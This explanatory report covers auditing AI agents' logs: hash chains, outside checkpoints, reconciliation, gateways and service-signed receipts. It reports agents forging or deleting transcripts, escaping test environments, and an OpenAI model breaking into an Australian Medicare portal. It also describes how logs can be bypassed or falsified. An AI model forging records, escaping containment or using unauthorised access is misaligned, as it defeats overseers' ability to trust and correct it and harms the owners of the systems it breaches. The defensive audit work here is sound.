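Write-once storage accepts new data but doesn't allow anyone to overwrite it. Schneier and Kelsey give a writable CD-ROM and a paper printout as examples in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. They point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires write-once hardware. However, the company usually owns the storage and could lose it or replace it with a new disc.

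A timestamping authority is an outside service that receives a hash of the log, but not the log itself, and returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. A company could still have two versions of a log timestamped and later produce whichever suited it, since a timestamp for one version doesn't reveal that the other exists.

A public transparency log makes this trick riskier because outsiders can see everything in it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates, using short proofs that a certificate is in the log and that the log hasn't split into two versions. People still have to check the log, because a company that submitted two conflicting checkpoints for the same day would be caught only if somebody noticed.

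A blockchain is a shared database that many computers copy and update under common rules, so no single operator can secretly change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the Flight Recorder's checkpoints on one. If a company submits two checkpoints for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. Everyone still has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to which recorder.

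| Place | Whom or what the parties must trust | Dispute it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The company that keeps it | An internal inquiry into whether an employee edited the log |
| Timestamping authority | The authority and its signing key | A supplier and a client who named the authority in their contract |
| Public transparency log | Its operator, plus outsiders who watch it | One company and many clients or regulators who should all see the same history |
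| Blockchain | The network's continued operation | Two companies that never agreed on a neutral party |

The advice here largely follows Bindschaedler and colleagues, who consider write-once storage with a hash chain sufficient for internal audits. They think a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The client in the office case could probably manage with a timestamping authority, or even a daily email containing the latest hash. A blockchain makes more sense when one company's agent gives work to another's and the companies later disagree about who authorised it.

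None of these places stores the log itself, so if the company loses the log, the checkpoint shows that something existed but not what it was. A checkpoint also doesn't show when an event happened. If the office agent's email went out at 14:03 and the company lodged the checkpoint at 15:00, somebody could have changed the entry in the 57 minutes between.

### What the Flight Recorder costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much time and storage these protections require by adding them one at a time. With all of them on, the recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. That is the total time for recording an event, although they describe it as time the system adds. The protections add about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with plain logging. A hundred thousand protected events would fill about 51 MB.

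The hash chain accounted for most of the time, adding about 42 microseconds to each structured entry. Every hundredth event took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also closed a batch, built its Merkle tree and signed a checkpoint. Software could do this extra work in the background.

The cost of checkpoints depends mainly on how many events each one covers. The table gives the cost for 100,000 events, at one event per second. The cheaper network is a "layer 2" blockchain, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum.

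| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Cheaper network | Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The $2.30 figure is partly measured and partly assumed. The researchers sent 100 checkpoints to a test network and found that each used about 91,800 units of gas, the measure of work these blockchains charge for. They assumed a price for gas and a price of $2,500 for the currency that pays for it. If either price doubled, the $2.30 would become $4.60, an increase most companies would hardly notice. The same change on Ethereum itself would add thousands of dollars.

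### What the tampering test caught

To test whether changes would be detected, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. They tried editing an entry, deleting one, swapping two, and creating a fork, which is a second version of the log that matches the first up to some point and then differs.

| Change | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and blockchain checkpoints |
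|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deletion | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected them because the recorder had already included that entry in the batch's root. There were no false alarms.

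The forks matter most for an audit of a company, because someone who rewrites a log and recomputes all its hashes produces a fork. Each version was internally consistent, so the researchers identified the false one only by comparing the versions with a blockchain checkpoint. Any other checkpoint outside the company's control should have worked too, but they didn't test one.

The perfect score on the tampering test mainly shows that the prototype works as designed, because a changed entry must produce a different hash if the hash function is sound and the code is correct. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and ran the test once, on an artificial log. They did not try to steal a key, delay a checkpoint or take over the recorder before it wrote an entry. An attacker might also cut off the end of the log after the last checkpoint, leaving a shorter log that passes every check. To detect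 that, an auditor needs a copy of the missing entries from another machine.

### After someone takes over the machine

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) shows how to protect the entries that a machine writes before an attacker takes control of it. The most important limit is that entries written after that point may be false, and no security measure can prevent this, as Schneier and Kelsey explain in the earlier version of this work.

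One method authenticates each log entry with a different key. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share the starting key. After using a key to authenticate an entry, the logging machine hashes that key to produce the next one, then destroys the old key.

If an attacker takes over the office agent's server at 14:30, when the log has 40 entries, they find key 41 but can't use it to work out the earlier key for the 14:03 email, so they can't forge a new version of that entry. They can delete the entry, but the trusted machine can compute every key from the start, so it will detect the gap when it next receives the log. However, an attacker who arrives after the server writes an entry but before it replaces the key can forge that entry.

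If an attacker breaks into the logging machine at 14:30, they can write false entries from then on that pass every check. Brömme gives the example of a compromised logger that suppresses a real message and seals a harmless substitute. An auditor who knows when the break-in happened can rely on the earlier entries and treat the later ones as doubtful. If nobody knows the time, the auditor can rely only on entries made before the last moment for which there is good evidence that the machine was secure.

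The attacker may be the agent itself. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete transcripts. A key that changes over time could protect entries written before such an attempt, provided the agent had no access to the logging machine until then.

The method is much less useful against a company that wants to deceive its auditor, because the company controls the machine from the first entry. Crosby and Wallach assume this harder case and never trust the logger. Whoever submits an event receives a signed checkpoint and immediately passes it to auditors. If the mail gateway submitted the office agent's email this way, the company couldn't later remove the entry without contradicting a checkpoint the auditors already had. The scheme still can't protect an event that nobody submitted.

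### Logs that must forget

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with laws that require companies to delete personal data. The office agent's log contains clients' names, balances and addresses. Under EU data protection law, a company must erase such data once the company no longer needs it and any legal retention period has ended, and a client can sometimes demand that it be erased earlier. But if the log is a hash chain, deleting an entry breaks the chain.

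Publishing only hashes may not be enough to comply with EU data protection law. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) treat hashes and encrypted copies of personal data as personal data too, and rule out technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply.

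A plain hash can reveal the data behind it. Someone who suspects that a log mentions one of 500 clients can hash all 500 email addresses and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a salt, a long random value that it keeps secret, to the data before hashing. Once the company deletes both the salt and the original data, nobody should be able to link the hash to a person, provided the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB generally considers unsalted hashes insufficient on a public blockchain and advises companies to keep the data itself elsewhere. It also recommends other tools where a company doesn't need a blockchain's strong integrity, which is probably the case for most internal audits.

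A company that stores the data separately can delete an entry's contents and leave the chain in place. Kodathala's system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the row in the log. An auditor can then verify that the entry existed and that its neighbours are unchanged, but can no longer read what the agent did. A company could use this to hide misconduct, so it would be sensible to log each deletion with its date and legal reason. Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger safeguard for routine deletion. Their tree lets a company prove that it deleted only the entries that an agreed rule allowed, such as those older than a certain date.

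### Opening three records out of a thousand

The Flight Recorder encrypts each record with its own key, so the company can let an auditor read three of the office agent's records without revealing the other 997.

It derives the keys in two steps, using a one-way function called HKDF:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

record key = HKDF(batch key, record number)

The company gives the auditor the three encrypted records and their keys, log entries and Merkle proofs. The auditor decrypts each record, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in its log entry. The auditor then follows the proof up to the checkpoint, which takes seven hashes when a batch has 100 events. If everything matches, the company has shown the original records. The auditor can't derive any other key, because the function can't be run backwards.

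An earlier design by Schneier and Kelsey gave every entry its own encryption key, and a trusted machine controlled which types of entry each reviewer could open. Reviewers could read an entry without being able to forge one.

The auditor depends on the company for the keys, and if the company also chooses which three records to open, it can choose harmless ones. The auditor should therefore select the records, using the unencrypted parts of the log, such as the time and the name of the tool. A court could also demand a batch key, which opens all 100 records in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the company cooperates.

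Deriving each record's key from a batch key also makes records harder to delete. If the company destroys the key to one client's record, it can derive that key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that it must therefore destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, it must also ensure that the master secret can't regenerate the batch key. The company would first have to encrypt the other 99 records again under new keys or lose them too. A separate random key for each record would be easier to destroy. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 records would take up only 3.2 MB, but the company would have to store them safely and make sure that no backup kept a copy of a deleted key.

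## Whether everything was recorded, and by whom

Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints protect an entry only after the harness has written it, so they don't help if the harness never recorded an action. Companies still offer signed logs as proof of everything an agent did, and people can easily make the mistake of accepting them because a log that passes every check looks complete.

### "Signed and unaltered, so complete"

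The argument that a signed and unaltered log is a full account needs four premises.

| Premise | What could establish it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company's key signed these entries | A valid signature | Someone stole the key |
| Nobody has changed them since | A hash chain and a checkpoint that an outsider holds | The company holds the only checkpoint |
| Each entry was true when the harness wrote it | Another party's record of the same event | The harness logged something that didn't happen |
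| Every relevant action has an entry | Another party's record that every action must reach | The harness left an action out |

If all four are true, the log is a full and accurate account. But signatures and hash chains can show only which key signed a record and whether the record was changed later. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness was not a goal of their Flight Recorder, because it can protect only the events that reach it.

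A log numbered from 1 to 1,000 without a gap can still be missing actions, because the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry. If it skipped a refund between entries 411 and 412, the numbers would still be consecutive.

Even an honest company's records can have omissions. Dai and colleagues found some when they ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If a model asks for three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it doesn't save the reply or the rejection. It treats some badly formed calls the same way. With one model, this happened in 19 of 28 runs, and each record still looked complete and orderly. An auditor couldn't tell from these records what the agent had tried before it settled on a permitted action.

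Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an outside log and found that 33 (9%) would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. An auditor cannot tell from a record alone whether it is one of the misleading ones.

### What a hash chain missed

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain can detect log records that are false from the start. Half of their 28 false records omitted a reply the model had given, and the other half contained a sentence it had never produced. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log the researchers kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

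The hash chain worked correctly, since nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them. The test involved only one harness and 14 short tasks, but the hash chain's score of zero should hold for any harness, because a hash chain compares a log only with its own earlier state. The outside log's perfect score is less general because it depends on what that log can observe, and the same researchers found events that their log could not observe.

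Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside log. Dai and colleagues showed language models 115 records with one alteration each and, in separate sessions, the unaltered originals. The best model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. A panel of people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The researchers had screened the alterations to ensure they were hard to spot, so clumsy changes would probably be easier to catch.

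Missing replies were even harder to detect. One model judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but it also judged 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful. For another model, the figures were 8 of 14 and 11 of 14, so neither model's judgments helped identify the records with missing replies.

### The two corollaries

Zhao proves that no improvement to the seal can solve this problem. In Zhao's model, the audited party writes its own log and may leave actions out but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever reaches them. The proofs rest on the lemma from the March email case: a "sound" decision rule, one that never gives a wrong finding, must answer "undecidable" when the same records could exist whether the claim is true or false.

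The coverage corollary concerns claims that every action met a policy, such as "the agent refunded no order twice in March". If the agent could have committed one more breach without changing any independent record, whatever else happened, then no sound rule can find the claim supported.

To prove this, take any history that fits the auditor's records. If it contains a breach, "supported" is wrong. If it contains none, add one double refund that the agent leaves out of its log and that, by assumption, no independent record shows. The auditor would have the same records, but the claim would now be false. A rule that answered "supported" for these records is therefore not sound.

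Under the same assumption, the completeness corollary shows that signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints lodged with an outsider can't justify a finding of "supported" as long as the audited party submits the entries. The proof again adds a double refund that the agent doesn't log. No entry changes, so every hash, signature and checkpoint stays the same and still verifies. The auditor again has identical records for a true claim and a false one.

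A checkpoint is independent evidence of what the company submitted, but it does not show that the company submitted everything. This limit is easy to miss because an outsider holds the checkpoints, so they look like independent records.

Neither proof is difficult, and financial auditors have long applied the same idea by tracing outside confirmations into a company's books. The corollaries are still useful to a buyer, because they imply that no product can prove a log complete by sealing it better. They are only minimum requirements, since the independent record must also be one that would show any breach. A bank statement would show a double refund to a customer's card, but not one issued as store credit.

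### Whether the audited party only omits

Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an action is the weakest part of the model, but the corollaries don't depend on it. If the party could invent entries as well as omit them, the auditor would have to rule out more possible histories, and support would be even harder to establish.

The assumption matters more when an auditor relies on the agent's own entry to show that something happened. Zhao does this when using one forbidden email to contradict the March claim, but an invented entry is unlikely in that case. Invented entries could make other claims look true. Suppose the shop says its agent checked the warehouse's records before every refund. Leaving entries out would only weaken this claim, and the easiest way to fake compliance would be to log checks that never took place.

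In the test by Dai and colleagues, half of the false records contained an invented action, and the hash chain accepted them all. False actions can also enter a log by accident. In the airline benchmark that Liu examined, most records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. Investigators have documented attempts by OpenAI's agents to forge transcripts, so a company's honesty may not be enough to justify assuming that its logs are accurate.

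Auditors would be safer treating every entry by the audited party as a claim that needs outside support, whichever finding it favours. Zhao's practical advice, to compare the log with an independent record in both directions, already covers most of this.

### A thousand refunds and 1,004 payments

The shop's agent logged 1,000 refunds in a month, but the bank's statement for that month shows 1,004 refund payments. A manager who compared only the totals would conclude that the log was missing four entries.

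In reconciliation, the auditor instead matches the two records entry by entry, using the order number, amount and date. Of the logged refunds, 988 match a payment and 12 do not. Another 16 payments have no log entry. That leaves 28 unexplained entries. Comparing totals missed most of them because refunds missing from one record offset those missing from the other. If each record had contained 16 unmatched entries, the totals would have agreed.

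| Group | Ordinary explanations | Worrying explanations | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 log entries with no payment | The bank paid early the next month; the customer's card had expired; the harness logged one refund twice | The harness logged a refund that the agent never requested | The payment service's list of requests; next month's statement |
| 16 payments with no log entry | The agent requested them last month; an employee issued them by hand | The harness dropped the entries; the agent paid by an unlogged route; a repeated request paid someone twice | Last month's log; the payment service's record of which program sent each request |
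| 988 matches | Both records describe the same payment | The shop did not owe the money | The warehouse's list of returns |

Tracing each logged refund to the bank's records tests whether it happened (occurrence). Tracing each refund in the bank's records back to the log tests whether it was logged (completeness). An auditor who works in only one direction will miss either the 12 or the 16.

The auditor should look for near matches before suspecting anyone. If the log shows a $60 refund for an order and the bank shows $66, that one refund appears in both unmatched groups. If nine refunds are like this, the auditor has nine wrong amounts, three logged refunds with no payment and seven payments with no log entry, and would ask different questions about each group.

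All 12 entries record that the payment service accepted the refund. It probably did, but a service can accept a refund before paying it, so some of those customers may still be waiting for their money. The effects field in the action record could not have shown whether they were paid, since it contains only the service's first reply.

The 16 payments can't yet be counted as breaches because an employee may have made them through the same account, as with the unlogged fourth email in March. The shop could easily remove this ambiguity by giving its agent a separate key to the payment service.

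These 16 payments also affect the earlier estimate that about 7% of the shop's refunds were not owed. The reviewer drew the sample for that estimate from the agent's log, so it could not have included any of them. If all 16 were wrong, the estimated total would rise from 70 to 86. It is better to reconcile the records first and then draw the sample from the combined list.

The auditor should also get the statement from the bank directly. The shop can't change the bank's records, but it could edit a copy or fail to mention a second account.

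### A gateway that every action must pass

Banks keep statements for their own reasons. For many other actions, nobody outside the harness keeps a record unless the company arranges it. One way to do this is to send every action of a certain kind through a gateway that the agent and its team don't control. For refunds, it could work like this:

1. The shop removes the payment service's key from the agent's software and gives it to the gateway, which another team or an outside firm runs.
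2. When the agent requests a refund, the harness sends the request to the gateway with a unique identifier.
3. The gateway logs the order number, amount and destination before it does anything else.
4. It checks the request against the shop's rules. If the request fails, the gateway logs the refusal and stops.
5. If the request passes, the gateway calls the payment service and logs the reply.
6. The gateway returns the reply to the harness, which writes its own entry with the same identifier.
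7. The auditor gets the gateway's log from whoever runs it and reconciles it with the harness's log in both directions.

Zhao recommends this arrangement for consequential actions and suggests that official guidance ask companies to name a second writer for each class of such actions. Unlike a bank statement, a gateway can also prevent harm, because it can refuse a refund before any money moves.

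The outside log that Dai and colleagues built is the best available test of the idea for agents. It captured everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. In 84 runs with matching rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The search for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

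In an earlier set of 115 altered records, the comparison detected 109 of the alterations. It also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and a longer list of exceptions reduced the false alarms from 37 to one. An auditor working with a new log format should probably expect similar false alarms, and should allow time to learn which differences are harmless.

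The researchers then gave a language model the matching rules and asked it to plant false entries that the comparison would miss. Of 100 attempts over two rounds, 35 got past the original rules. A one-line repair, made before the second round, stopped all 50 attempts in that round. The repaired rules were stricter and also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

A gateway's log is complete only if there is no way around the gateway. Dai and colleagues confined each of the 84 runs to a network whose only exit led through their logging software, and no other outside connection succeeded. This would be much harder for a shop with a dozen suppliers and some forgotten passwords. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments meant to contain them, so it's not safe to assume an agent will keep to the approved route.

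Some actions never reach a gateway. If the agent reads a customer file already on its own machine, no request leaves the machine. The outside log also covered processes and files to capture such actions. When a process ran at the very end of a run, however, the log could show whether it had succeeded but not what it had printed.

As in the March case, a customer who distrusts the whole shop may not accept a log from a gateway run by the shop's own IT department. Dai and colleagues also had to assume an honest operator for their outside log. They then retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs and found them identical to those in the log. This check is useful wherever a provider keeps such copies and will release them, but it covers only what the model received and wrote.

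Keeping two logs also takes storage and creates a second store of private data. In one set of runs, the outside log needed to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The researchers' version was 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each rewrite. Zhao advises gateways to keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For refunds that might be five or six fields, which would take little storage. The larger problem is probably that a broken gateway stops every refund, which may tempt a busy manager to let the agent bypass it.

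### Receipts signed by the service

When a company runs its own gateway, outsiders still have to trust the company. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should write the record instead. Its protocol, Sello, distinguishes an agent's owner, for whom the agent acts, from the operator that runs it. If a shop rents its refund agent from a software firm, the shop is the owner and the firm is the operator.

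1. The shop creates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting receipts and a private one for reading them.
2. The agent's authorization token, which it shows to every service it calls, contains the public key. The token issuer signs the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
3. The agent asks the payment service to refund $60 and presents the token.
4. The payment service checks the token and then makes or refuses the payment.
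5. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply.
6. The service encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key, signs it with its own private key and posts it to a public transparency log.
7. The shop later searches the log for receipts that carry a hash of its token, checks each signature and decrypts the contents.

The software firm can't forge or alter a receipt because it doesn't have the payment service's signing key. It can edit its own log, but the shop can compare that log with the receipts and find the difference.

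Receipts take little computing time to create and verify. In Figuera's tests, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt of 467 bytes, and an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests ran on a laptop with a simulated log, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real one. A service could post its receipts in the background without delaying its reply to the agent.

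Sello, like a gateway, misses actions that don't pass through it. An agent produces no receipts when it acts without calling a service or calls one outside the scheme. An owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted without being recorded. Figuera suggests that certain services could send regular signals during a session, so that their absence would be suspicious, but hasn't built this and notes that an operator could block the signals.

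A service might also help the operator by signing a false receipt. Figuera answers that a genuine action often involves several services, so a false receipt may stand out because no other service has a matching receipt. That would work for a holiday booking with an airline, a hotel and a bank, but not for a refund that involves only the payment service.

The public log can also return incomplete search results. A proof that a receipt is in the log doesn't show that a search returned every matching receipt. A log operator could hold 20 matching receipts and return ten, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log and search it privately, or services could post to several logs at once. Figuera leaves the problem unsolved in the current version.

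Sello is designed to protect an owner from an operator, which is a narrower purpose than auditing. If a customer complains about the shop, the shop is the audited party, and only the shop can decrypt the receipts, so it could show the auditor only the harmless ones. Figuera mentions that services could also encrypt each receipt for a regulator. This extension has not been built, but it seems more important for audits than anything in the current version.

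The most immediate obstacle is that no services take part. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026 and answered the question of why any service would send receipts with "they wouldn't". A service would have to manage keys and change its software so that somebody else could audit an agent, and the receipts might later be used as evidence against it. Figuera hopes that regulation, payment systems that require receipts, or customers who pay more for them could change this. The EU's AI Act is a weak candidate for such regulation because its logging duties fall on the companies that provide or use high-risk systems, not on the services their agents call.

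For now, auditors will find records that outside parties already keep more useful, such as bank statements, courier scans and suppliers' invoices. These are less convenient than signed receipts and weren't designed for agents, but the parties that keep them have their own reasons to make them accurate.

### Cruise's report on its 2023 crash

When a company's own systems hold the only detailed record of an incident, an outsider depends on what the company reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

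The car's cameras recorded the dragging, and Cruise employees knew about it by the next morning. According to the US Justice Department, Cruise left it out of the written report it sent to the federal road safety regulator that day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and that Cruise had shown it only the video up to the first stop. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the full video.

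A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had internet problems, and that they hadn't pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise accepted the conclusions and replaced much of its leadership. In September 2024, it agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In a November agreement with prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

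Nobody has suggested that the car's recording was incomplete or altered. A hash chain over the car's data would have passed verification, but a regulator who read only Cruise's report would still have had the wrong account of the crash. The remedy in a case like this is to give regulators a right to obtain the original record, which is simpler than any new technology.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

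In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

The car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it could not find the data. According to an August 2025 Washington Post report, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered information from the wrecked car's computer showing that the upload had taken place. Tesla then located the data on its servers.

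Tesla's lawyer told the Post that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything on purpose. Tesla also argued that the data helped its case because the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal.

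The plaintiffs were lucky that the deleted copy was recoverable, because it showed that more evidence existed than Tesla had produced. The car was only partly an independent record, since Tesla's software had written both copies and the car couldn't reveal anything the software never recorded. When an agent runs entirely on its company's servers, outsiders have no device like the car from which to recover a copy.

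### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked the safety measures in its public products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the model's task was to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't find the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's models also accessed three other Australian government websites without permission that month.

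The breach of the Medicare portal took place on 18 June, US time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn mainly from documents released in parliament. By then, OpenAI had reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff read the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

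The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known what its own logs contained for up to 55 of those days, but for at least 29 it knew and Australia did not. Australia's own agencies hadn't detected anything, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and the government wasn't confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

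The published accounts don't fully agree. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But Stanciuc, reporting on OpenAI's apology less than three weeks later, wrote that the model took login credentials from the Medicare portal. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, or the two accounts may use "credentials" differently. Outsiders could not check, because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by late September (Martin, 2026, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*). Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic have much the same problem, because they can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

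Without the logs, people disagreed even about whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin describes archived code from the portal that directed visitors to an address with no login, so the agent might simply have gone where the site sent it. But OpenAI says in its email that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, read parts of internal program files, and created a test file. This is fairly strong evidence, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, but it is still OpenAI's summary of its own records.

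OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post summarising the statement, OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI said that its models had taken no records about individual patients. It promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

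Anyone else who found the portal's weakness during those 29 days could have exploited it. A two-line warning would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking, though wanting to finish an investigation first is understandable because an early report may be wrong.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. A reporting duty could shorten the 29 days, depending on the deadline it sets. It would do less to shorten the time before that, since a company can't report a breach it hasn't found. If the portal kept an ordinary log of requests, Services Australia had an independent record of the agent's visit from the first day. But nobody had a reason to compare it with OpenAI's logs until OpenAI's email arrived.
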